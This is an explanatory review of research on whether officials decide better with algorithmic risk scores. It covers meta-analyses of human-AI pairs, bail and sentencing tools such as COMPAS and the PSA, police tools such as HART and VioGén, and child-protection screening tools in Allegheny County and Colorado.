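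*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that compared people's own judgements with formulas or other fixed procedures for predicting human health and behaviour. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the others, the two did about equally well. The studies did not test people working with a formula, so they show why an algorithm is hard for a pair to beat, but not whether a pair can beat it.

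In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in which people worked with AI on a task. They included only papers that reported how well the people alone, the AI alone and the pair performed, with enough statistical detail to compare them. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these gave 370 results from 106 experiments.

The reviewers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of about five points. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

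The average combines opposite results, depending on which partner was stronger. The pair beat both partners when people did better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI did better (g = −0.54). The reviewers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust themselves. Who makes the final decision probably matters too. People made it in more than 95% of the systems, and their own judgement is a good starting point only if it is better than the AI's.

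The effect also depended on the type of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better on tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero. The result for decision tasks is more relevant to bail or benefits, where officials also choose from set options. Showing how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

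For the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, so that the analysis can update itself as new work appears. Its October 2026 version covers 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new since the earlier review. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This shortfall shrank to −0.20 when the reviewers left out the most unusual experiments. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways, which may explain the result.

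*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the shortfall was fading. That is now less likely, at least for generative AI, because the 2026 review also found a shortfall. Both reviews also found signs that small studies exaggerate how much AI helps people, so the gains over people alone may be somewhat smaller than they appear.

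### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

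Pairs did slightly better on average than the better partner alone when participants got feedback (g = 0.12), and worse when they got none (g = −0.17). The gap was largest when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Explanations may help people who can check them and mislead people who can't. But the evidence for this is thin, because both positive estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others.

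Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experiment can fairly judge people's decisions only if it defines the right decision in every situation participants might face. Berger and colleagues report that Hullman's team also argues that many studies don't give even a perfectly rational participant enough information to find the right answer. If an experimenter shows people a risk score of 45 without telling them how much worse a wrong release is than a needless detention, nobody can work out whether to detain. A participant who then departs from the algorithm has not necessarily made a mistake.

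Both criticisms suggest that pairs could perform better under better conditions. But the conditions that Berger and colleagues recommend are hard to create in public offices. A judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant has been arrested again, and never learns whether a detained defendant would have been. A social worker who closes a case may hear of it again only if something goes wrong. Selective labels therefore make it harder for officials to learn from their overrides and for researchers to count how many were correct.

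### How laboratory tasks differ from public decisions

The experiments probably underrate officials in one respect. People who judged hotel reviews or photographs of birds saw the same item as the algorithm, so they had little chance to notice relevant facts it lacked. A judge who hears from lawyers or a social worker who visits a home can learn facts that no database holds, which is the main reason for expecting officials to correct an algorithm. Many participants were also crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and the 2026 review found that they gained less from AI than other participants did.

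Other laboratory conditions favour the pair. Researchers know the right answer for every photograph, whereas a court's records show arrests rather than offences. Participants also have no reason to fear the blame that councils described to the CDEI when a social worker dismisses a warning and a child comes to harm.

The tools differ as well. The 2026 review excluded simple predictive models like the score in Daniel's town. The 2024 review is closer, since most of the AI in it was not generative, but it measured average performance, mostly on a single scale such as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in bail decisions or radiology it may be worth keeping a person who reduces rare but very serious mistakes, even if the algorithm is more accurate on average. An experiment that counts every mistake equally would miss this benefit.

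The results also vary too much for the average to predict how any one scheme will do. In the 2024 review, about 98% of the variation in how pairs compared with the better partner came from real differences between experiments, not chance. To find out whether its staff and a new risk tool will do better together, a council has to test the pair on its own kind of case and also test the tool alone.

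## Do judges and police officers decide better with risk scores?

Risk scores have not yet clearly improved judges' decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An algorithm deciding alone might predict better than most judges who will miss court or be arrested again, but this depends on the algorithm, the judge and where officials set the threshold. There is much less evidence on police officers.

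### What an algorithm might achieve alone

Judges in New York City decide whether to release a defendant by predicting whether that person would miss a court date (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the city's past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. They estimated that it could cut crime, measured as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

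Because of selective labels, the researchers had to estimate for their simulation how detained people would have behaved if released. They based these estimates on the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, then checked the results against differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants behaved, so they can have the algorithm pick ten of them to detain. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

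Two other assumptions matter more for anyone hoping to copy the result. The simulation assumes that the court always follows the algorithm's recommendation and that judges care only about what the algorithm predicts. To address the second assumption, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues checked whether the gains required more violent crime or wider racial gaps, and found that they did not. But their simulation still did not let judges overrule the algorithm.

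In a later paper, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* Because this is a lower bound, it doesn't show how well the other judges predict risk.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the American reoffending score that the CDEI used as its example of conflicting definitions of fairness, became famous because of a ProPublica investigation. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later arrests. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated a score of 5 or higher, which the developer labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would be arrested again within two years. These were their results.

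| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high labels that were right | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled medium or high risk. The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), pointed to the third row. Its *Response to ProPublica* reanalysed the journalists' data and rejected the charge of racial bias, arguing that the labels were about equally reliable for both groups.

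Chouldechova's equation implies that if the labels had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of people who were arrested again, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the gap therefore follows from the base rates and the aim of making the labels equally reliable, though this does not lessen the harm to someone jailed because of a wrong label.

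A less famous result in the same data should worry a judge more, because it violates the standard Northpointe relied on. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61% of men but only 48% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who reads "high" the same way for both will overestimate women's risk of reoffending. The company sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The investigation did not examine how judges used the COMPAS scores, so it does not show how many people went to jail because of them. Its table would have been the same if judges had ignored every score.

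### Can untrained people match the score?

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, two computer scientists at Dartmouth College, compared COMPAS with the predictions of 400 online workers. The workers read short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, with sex, age and criminal history, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Individual workers were right 62% of the time. Their pooled answers were right in 67% of cases and COMPAS in 65.2%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A formula that used only age and the number of past convictions did as well as COMPAS.

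The crowd and COMPAS also made different mistakes. They agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants, which, given their accuracy rates, means both were right in about 51% of cases and both wrong in about 18%. In the other 31%, the crowd was right slightly more often than COMPAS. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right in about 81% of cases, so a pair had room to do much better than either alone. Someone who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would have reached 66%.

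equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the journal that published the study, objected that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed the product. They wrote that COMPAS used 137 pieces of information, whereas the company said that most of these measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The objection is fair, but it doesn't touch the comparison of accuracy. Lawyers have since put the result to work. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes commentators who cite it to argue that statistical tools tell a court nothing that ordinary people could not work out for themselves.

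Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's experiment had overstated how well people predict reoffending. Dressel and Farid told participants after every answer whether they had been right, feedback that judges don't get. They also used a sample in which 48% of people reoffended, so guessing that half would reoffend was close to the true rate. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and then changed these conditions.

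A replication under the original conditions found nearly the same result, with people right in 64% of cases and COMPAS in 65%. The researchers then asked participants to predict violent reoffending, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit. COMPAS was right in 89% of cases, and people who received feedback were right in 83%. People without feedback were right in only 60%, because they expected far too much violence even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was.

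A tool that predicted no violence from anyone would also have scored 89%, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In one set of cases, which gave 15 facts about each person, the half that participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an established risk score, and 80% for the researchers' own formula. Having more facts about each person improved the formula's rankings but barely improved the participants' rankings.

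These results favour the algorithm when outcomes are rare, files are long and feedback is limited, as in court. But the participants were online workers reading a paragraph each, and they never saw the score, so we don't know whether they would have used it well.

### What judges did with scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky gave judges a risk rating for each defendant and left them free to ignore it. Court staff answered 12 questions about the defendant and added up the points, but judges saw only the resulting risk band (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). A pending case counted for seven points, and a missed court date, a past misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse counted for two each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate band. A past felony conviction added one more point, which would have made that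 defendant high risk.

In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for people with low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases fell into those bands, but in the months before the law, judges had released people without money bail in only 32% of them. The economist Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law's effects, in 2018. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a network of lawyers. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. Stevenson also found that this increase shrank as judges returned to their old habits.

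Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same law and found that decisions without money bail increased by about 50%. From a starting share of 32%, that is a rise of about 16 points, to roughly 48%. This can be consistent with the previous result because many of those defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway, so the law saved them money more often than it kept them out of jail.

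Albright mainly wanted to know why judges changed their decisions. The state had calculated the scores in the same way before the law, and judges could already see them, so the law mostly added a recommendation to an existing prediction. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which got none. Some judges had ignored the scores until the law required them to look, which might have inflated the estimated effect. After accounting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

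Albright favours the explanation that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame with whoever wrote it if the person they release then commits a crime. British councils described the same fear of blame to the CDEI, but in Kentucky the recommendation eased it. This suggests that the default a public body writes into its software can matter as much as the quality of the prediction. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, although it changed its predictions at the same time.

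Judges' freedom to override the recommendations also allowed unequal treatment. In a 2019 paper on the Kentucky law, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the study of recommendations, reported that some decision-makers followed the advice more than others. If the judges who follow it most sit in mostly white counties, white defendants gain more from the reform, even if every judge treats the defendants in their own court alike.

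In Virginia, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac examined a risk score that judges saw when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. After the score was introduced, people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. These changes roughly cancelled out, and Stevenson and Doleac detected no overall fall in imprisonment or reoffending. Judges also often treated young defendants more leniently than their scores indicated. Youth raises a risk score because it is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but many judges think it also makes a person less to blame. These overrides were therefore mistakes if judged only by predicted risk, but a judge who thinks sentences should also reflect blame would call them correct.

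More troublingly, a risk estimate made judges in one experiment harsher on poorer defendants and more lenient on affluent ones. The judges read invented cases in which the defendant was either affluent or relatively poor, and some also saw an estimate of the chance of reoffending. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reports that without the estimate, judges were more likely to imprison the affluent defendant (59.5%) than the poorer one (45.8%). With it, the figures were 44.4% and 61.2%. Perhaps judges saw poverty as an excuse until the estimate led them to see it as a sign of risk. They may be more careful in court, where real people's liberty is at stake, but testing only the score's accuracy would not have revealed this effect.

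### The few judges who beat the algorithm

None of this shows whether overrides are right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the accuracy of overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial score. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, which makes mistakes easier to define.

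Judges override the algorithm for two reasons that are hard to tell apart. They may want to release more people than its threshold allows, or they may think it has misjudged a particular defendant. The researchers separated the two by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 70 people in 100, they compared the outcome with what would have happened if the judge had released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who only wants a different threshold will match the algorithm exactly, while one who overrides it for particular defendants will do better or worse depending on skill. The researchers used the records of more lenient judges to estimate outcomes for the people a judge detained.

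On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with what it would have been under the algorithm. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and they are the best evidence that pairing judges with an algorithm can work in a courtroom. Little in their profiles would help a court identify them. Their experience, politics, demographics and release rates were similar to their colleagues', though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, and for defendants with similar records.

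The skilled judges differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the court record. The skilled judges did better than these predictions, so they must have been gaining something useful from outside the record. The other judges did worse than the predictions, which means that the extra information was adding noise to their decisions.

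The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk, and relied more on money bail. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they detained more low-risk people. In a survey, they also rated race and other demographic factors as far more important than the skilled judges did. Skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, and were more likely to order treatment or counselling.

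The estimates come from one city and extrapolate from trends among lenient judges to cases in which nobody saw the outcome, though the results held up when the researchers varied the method and the definition of misconduct. Still, they suggest that a uniform policy on overrides is a mistake. Banning overrides would lose the best judges' knowledge, while trusting every judge equally would allow many overrides that are no better than chance. The researchers suggest learning from the best judges and constraining the worst, but few courts measure their judges well enough to do either.

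### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* makes the most direct comparison of all three options, using a randomised trial of 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each hearing, a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula that the county can adjust then turns the scores into a recommendation.

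The published counts show how the judge and the score differed. In cases without the PSA, the researchers calculated what it would have recommended.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |
| Score recommended cash bail | 344 (36%) | 335 (35%) |
| Judge more lenient than the score | 195 | 162 |
| Judge harsher than the score | 89 | 70 |

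Seeing the recommendation reduced how often the judge disagreed with it, from 30% of cases to 24%, but the judge imposed cash bail about as often. When the recommendation shown was cash bail, the judge still decided against it in nearly half of cases (162 of 335).

The score did not improve the judge's decisions. The rates of needless bail, mistaken release and mistakes overall were statistically indistinguishable with and without it. The judge also showed no sign of knowing when to override the score.

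The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have caused no trouble. This was especially clear for non-white defendants, although race is not one of the score's inputs. The researchers also had Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, decide each case from the same facts that the PSA uses. It was also harsher than the judge and required bail needlessly more often. Llama 3 is now an old model, but a newer one would still have had only a dozen facts about each person.

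How the judge alone compares with the score alone depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. For new violent crimes, the judge was clearly better if a mistaken release counted as less than about 2.9 times as bad as needless bail. Above that ratio, the data don't show which was better. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 100 to one in either direction.

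The researchers also looked for the best way to combine the judge's decisions with the score. Under the rule they found, the judge would see the score only when the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime were fairly high and the tool had flagged a danger of violence. This would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases, which hardly justifies using an algorithm. The data are interim, so the final results could differ. They also come from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

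### Why the studies disagree

The algorithm seems to perform better than most judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, but worse than the judge in Dane County. Differences in what the studies compared explain much of this conflict.

Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and an algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County trial evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, including their harsher threshold. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations if its threshold is too harsh. Suppose a court has 100 defendants, of whom police would arrest 20 again if the court released everyone. A judge detains 20 people and is right about eight, so the judge makes 24 mistakes (12 needless detentions and 12 wrong releases). An algorithm that also detained 20 people might be right about ten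 and make only 20 mistakes. If officials set its threshold so that it detains 40, it might catch 13 of those who would be arrested but detain 27 people needlessly, for a total of 34 mistakes.

The Dane County result therefore partly reflects the county's formula. If the formula had recommended cash bail less often, the score might have matched or outperformed the judge. Nobody has shown that it would have, however, and defendants in a real court face the formula that officials chose.

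The judges also differ. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, a trial in a single county could easily have tested an unusually good judge, or an algorithm unusually poor for local conditions. The algorithms differ in kind as well. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York's own cases, while the PSA adds up a few whole-number weights so that any clerk can check the sum.

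The Kentucky and Virginia studies instead measure what changes when a whole court system adopts a score. The size of the effect depends on how closely judges follow it. Even a very accurate score does little if judges ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it only for some defendants.

Current evidence gives courts little reason to expect that a risk score alone will improve a judge's decisions. If accuracy is all that counts, there is a serious case for replacing most bail judges with a well-tuned algorithm, but it rests on simulations and on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

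### Police, prisons and probation

In 2020 the CDEI found very few such tools in use in British policing, even as the government was putting £63.7 million into police technology. Durham's HART, the best known, sorted arrested people into low, moderate and high risk bands. Its designers considered missing a dangerous person worse than raising a false alarm, so they built it to overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it.

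Caution could harm suspects in this case, because custody officers used HART to help choose people for Checkpoint, a programme that offered people at moderate risk help with problems such as addiction instead of prosecution. Someone whom HART wrongly placed in the high band could therefore lose the chance to avoid a criminal record. Durham stopped using the tool in 2020.

Spain's VioGén system is far larger. Police officers who take a report of violence by a partner or former partner fill in a questionnaire, and the system calculates the risk of further violence, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, which makes sense because missing a danger is far worse than sending a needless patrol. But an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases, so in practice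 the woman's protection depends on the questionnaire. The score may be good, or busy officers may have stopped questioning it, and the agreement rate alone can't show which.

Prisons and probation services in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) for two decades, and the Ministry of Justice has been developing a successor called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths. OASys uses formulas to estimate the chance of reoffending from facts such as age and past convictions. A member of staff, who can see the formulas' results, judges how likely the person is to cause serious harm. These assessments inform sentence plans, supervision after release and reports to the Parole Board.

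This division of labor leaves people to judge the risk of serious harm, which may be the part of the job they do worst. Serious harm is rare, and Lin and colleagues found that people without feedback overestimated risk most when outcomes were rare. Their participants were online workers reading a paragraph, and trained probation officers who meet the person may well do better. But formulas also predict rare events poorly. In Broward County, only 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime were later charged with one, so an officer who treated that label as a fact would usually have been wrong.

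## Do caseworkers correct the errors of welfare and child protection algorithms?

Caseworkers can correct an algorithm's errors when they know something about the family, can check the records themselves and have the authority to disagree. The best evidence comes from American child protection hotlines, where staff have all three. Welfare agencies in Poland and the Netherlands gave their staff much less information, and Australia largely removed human review.

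### How Allegheny County scores a call

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score at its child protection hotline since August 2016. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers the facts and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation for the most serious allegations, such as bodily injury and sexual abuse, so the score matters only for other reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

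*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a reported child from home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. Both used county records about everyone named in the report, including past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health services. The program turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score that either model gave any child in the family, so larger families had more chances of a high score.

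In Allegheny County, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", which meant an investigation unless a supervisor rejected it. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018. Spanish police agreed with VioGén far more often.

The score did not use the new allegation. Staff heard the caller, while the models processed hundreds of old records that no screener had time to read in full, so each could correct the other's errors. But the models did not predict abuse itself. Allegheny County's current description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls the score the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The first version predicted removals, which depend on officials' decisions, and new reports, which depend on whether somebody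 calls.

### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a software fault gave researchers an unplanned test. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high for some families. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, for decisions up to December 2017.

Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

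Staff had not followed the score blindly either. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score called for a mandatory flag, they investigated at about the same rate no matter how low the displayed score was, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support these choices. In the same 11 to 15 band, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

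Staff caught fewer of the scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory flag on the screen, and 57% of those whose flag was a mistake. Screeners may have followed so many mistaken flags because they needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

The "correct" score in this study is only the score the tool would have shown with the right data. The study therefore shows staff working around a data fault, which is easier than spotting a family the model misjudges even when its data are accurate. Staff could work around the fault because the county's records system still held the true facts and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed.

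De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for doubt. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. New staff may defer to the score, or they may lack the habits of veterans, who investigated far more families at any given score. If new staff do defer, a county could lose its ability to catch errors as its experienced staff retire, even if the software stays the same.

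### Did staff narrow the racial gap?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the tool decide which families to investigate. They assumed that the county would have investigated every family with a score of 15 or more, the range labelled high risk. On that assumption, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was nine points.

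The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, partly because some children had more than one ID number. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with the data the county recommended and got these results.

| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
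| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held, since the racial gap in staff decisions was much smaller than the tool alone would have produced. But the gap in their decisions had been only slightly larger before they had the tool. Staff seem to have prevented the tool from widening the racial gap, and there is little sign in these figures that the tool helped them narrow it.

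The comparison also depends on the threshold, as it did in Dane County. At a threshold of 15, following the tool would have meant investigating about 59% of Black and white children in the new data, compared with the roughly 47% that staff investigated. A higher threshold might have produced a smaller gap between Black and white children. In their original data, however, Cheng and colleagues found a larger gap for the tool than for staff at every threshold they tried, from 10 to 20.

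A second analysis did not reproduce the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these data could not show which was more accurate. The measure of accuracy is also unreliable. It counts an investigation as right if the authorities removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But an investigation can lead to a removal and may prevent a second report, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

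A smaller racial gap also doesn't prove that decisions are fairer. It could leave some Black children unprotected if Black children in the county face more danger, or correct an injustice if neighbours and professionals are too quick to report Black families. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors, some of whom believed that Black families were reported too readily. Several also said that the tool scored families too high for using public services. One pointed out that families with private insurance see private therapists, whose records the county doesn't hold. Bristol's hub could have the same weakness. The tool also gave a score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody, and the caseworker wanted to close the report because an investigation would achieve nothing.

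These explanations make sense, but the interviews took place in 2021, about three years after the last decisions in the data. The researchers also showed figures on the racial gap to the staff before asking how they made fair decisions, so some answers may reflect hindsight.

The county's own evidence on race is more favourable to the tool. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a county-commissioned evaluation by two Stanford researchers. They compared decisions from before the launch with those made between October 2019 and March 2021, and estimated that the racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%. The county's table does not mark that change as statistically significant, but it does mark a 46% reduction that another team estimated from the county's data by a different method.

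The Stanford researchers also tracked reports that the law required the county to investigate, which the tool could not have affected. After the launch, the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% among the mandatory reports, so other changes in the county probably explain most of the drop. Such changes weaken any comparison between years, particularly when the later period includes a pandemic.

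### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial avoids this problem because the same events affect both groups. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026) reports on a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The first time a team discussed a family, a computer randomly determined whether the team could see a risk score for its children. The family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, so the researchers could follow 4,681 children who either always or never had a score available.

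The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The chance of removal was 48% at a score of 20, 14% at 15, and less than 0.5% at 1. The model used the family's history but no information about the new allegation. Staff could have looked up nearly everything it used, so it mainly saved them the work of summarizing a long record.

One team member read out the report, then another, usually a supervisor, opened the score and told the team. They then discussed the case until everyone agreed. They could ignore the score and faced no penalty for not opening it, but their notes recorded it in at least 73% of the cases that had one. Training before the trial stressed that history should not settle a case. For example, if there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no record, the law required an investigation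 whatever the score.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. These are a better test than removals or new reports because they don't come from the social workers' own decisions. The study counted only visits that came at least 30 days after a child entered the trial, since an investigation may itself send a child to a doctor.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% limit. The researchers also combined six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, urgent admissions and exposure to drugs, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, and a difference at least that large would appear by chance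 4.6% of the time if the tool had no effect. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, though other methods gave similar results.

The improvement was greatest among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, although the researchers had not planned this test. Admissions that doctors coded as maltreatment also fell, by 16%, but there were too few to rule out chance. The study is part of a research programme led by the tool's developers, which is another reason to want the result repeated elsewhere. Still, of the field studies of public-sector risk scores described here, it has the most direct evidence that giving officials a score made people safer.

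### How a score helped people who did not follow it

The teams got these results by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by obeying the algorithm. They investigated about 30% of families with or without it, and seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Children whom they decided not to investigate later had less harm recorded in hospital if the team had seen a score. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not.

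Two hypothetical families show how this can happen. One scores 19 because of years of contact with the authorities, and a social worker already visits every week. The other scores 9, but the mother's new partner moved in last month and a teacher has noticed bruises. The first family may be at higher risk overall, but an extra investigation would probably help the second more. The model estimates how likely a bad outcome is and doesn't measure how much a visit would help.

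The teams' notes suggest that the score directed their attention to that second question. When they saw a score, the teams were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that separate a family's past from its present. Grimon and Mills think a quick summary of the past left more time to discuss what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those where the teams' notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to discuss a family's history.

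The results on inequality are weaker. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had more hospital harm than other children. The tool appeared to shrink these gaps by 50% to 80%, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out no change. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction, which the researchers later traced to a software error in the calculation. The Allegheny summary predates this correction and lists the Colorado result as significant.

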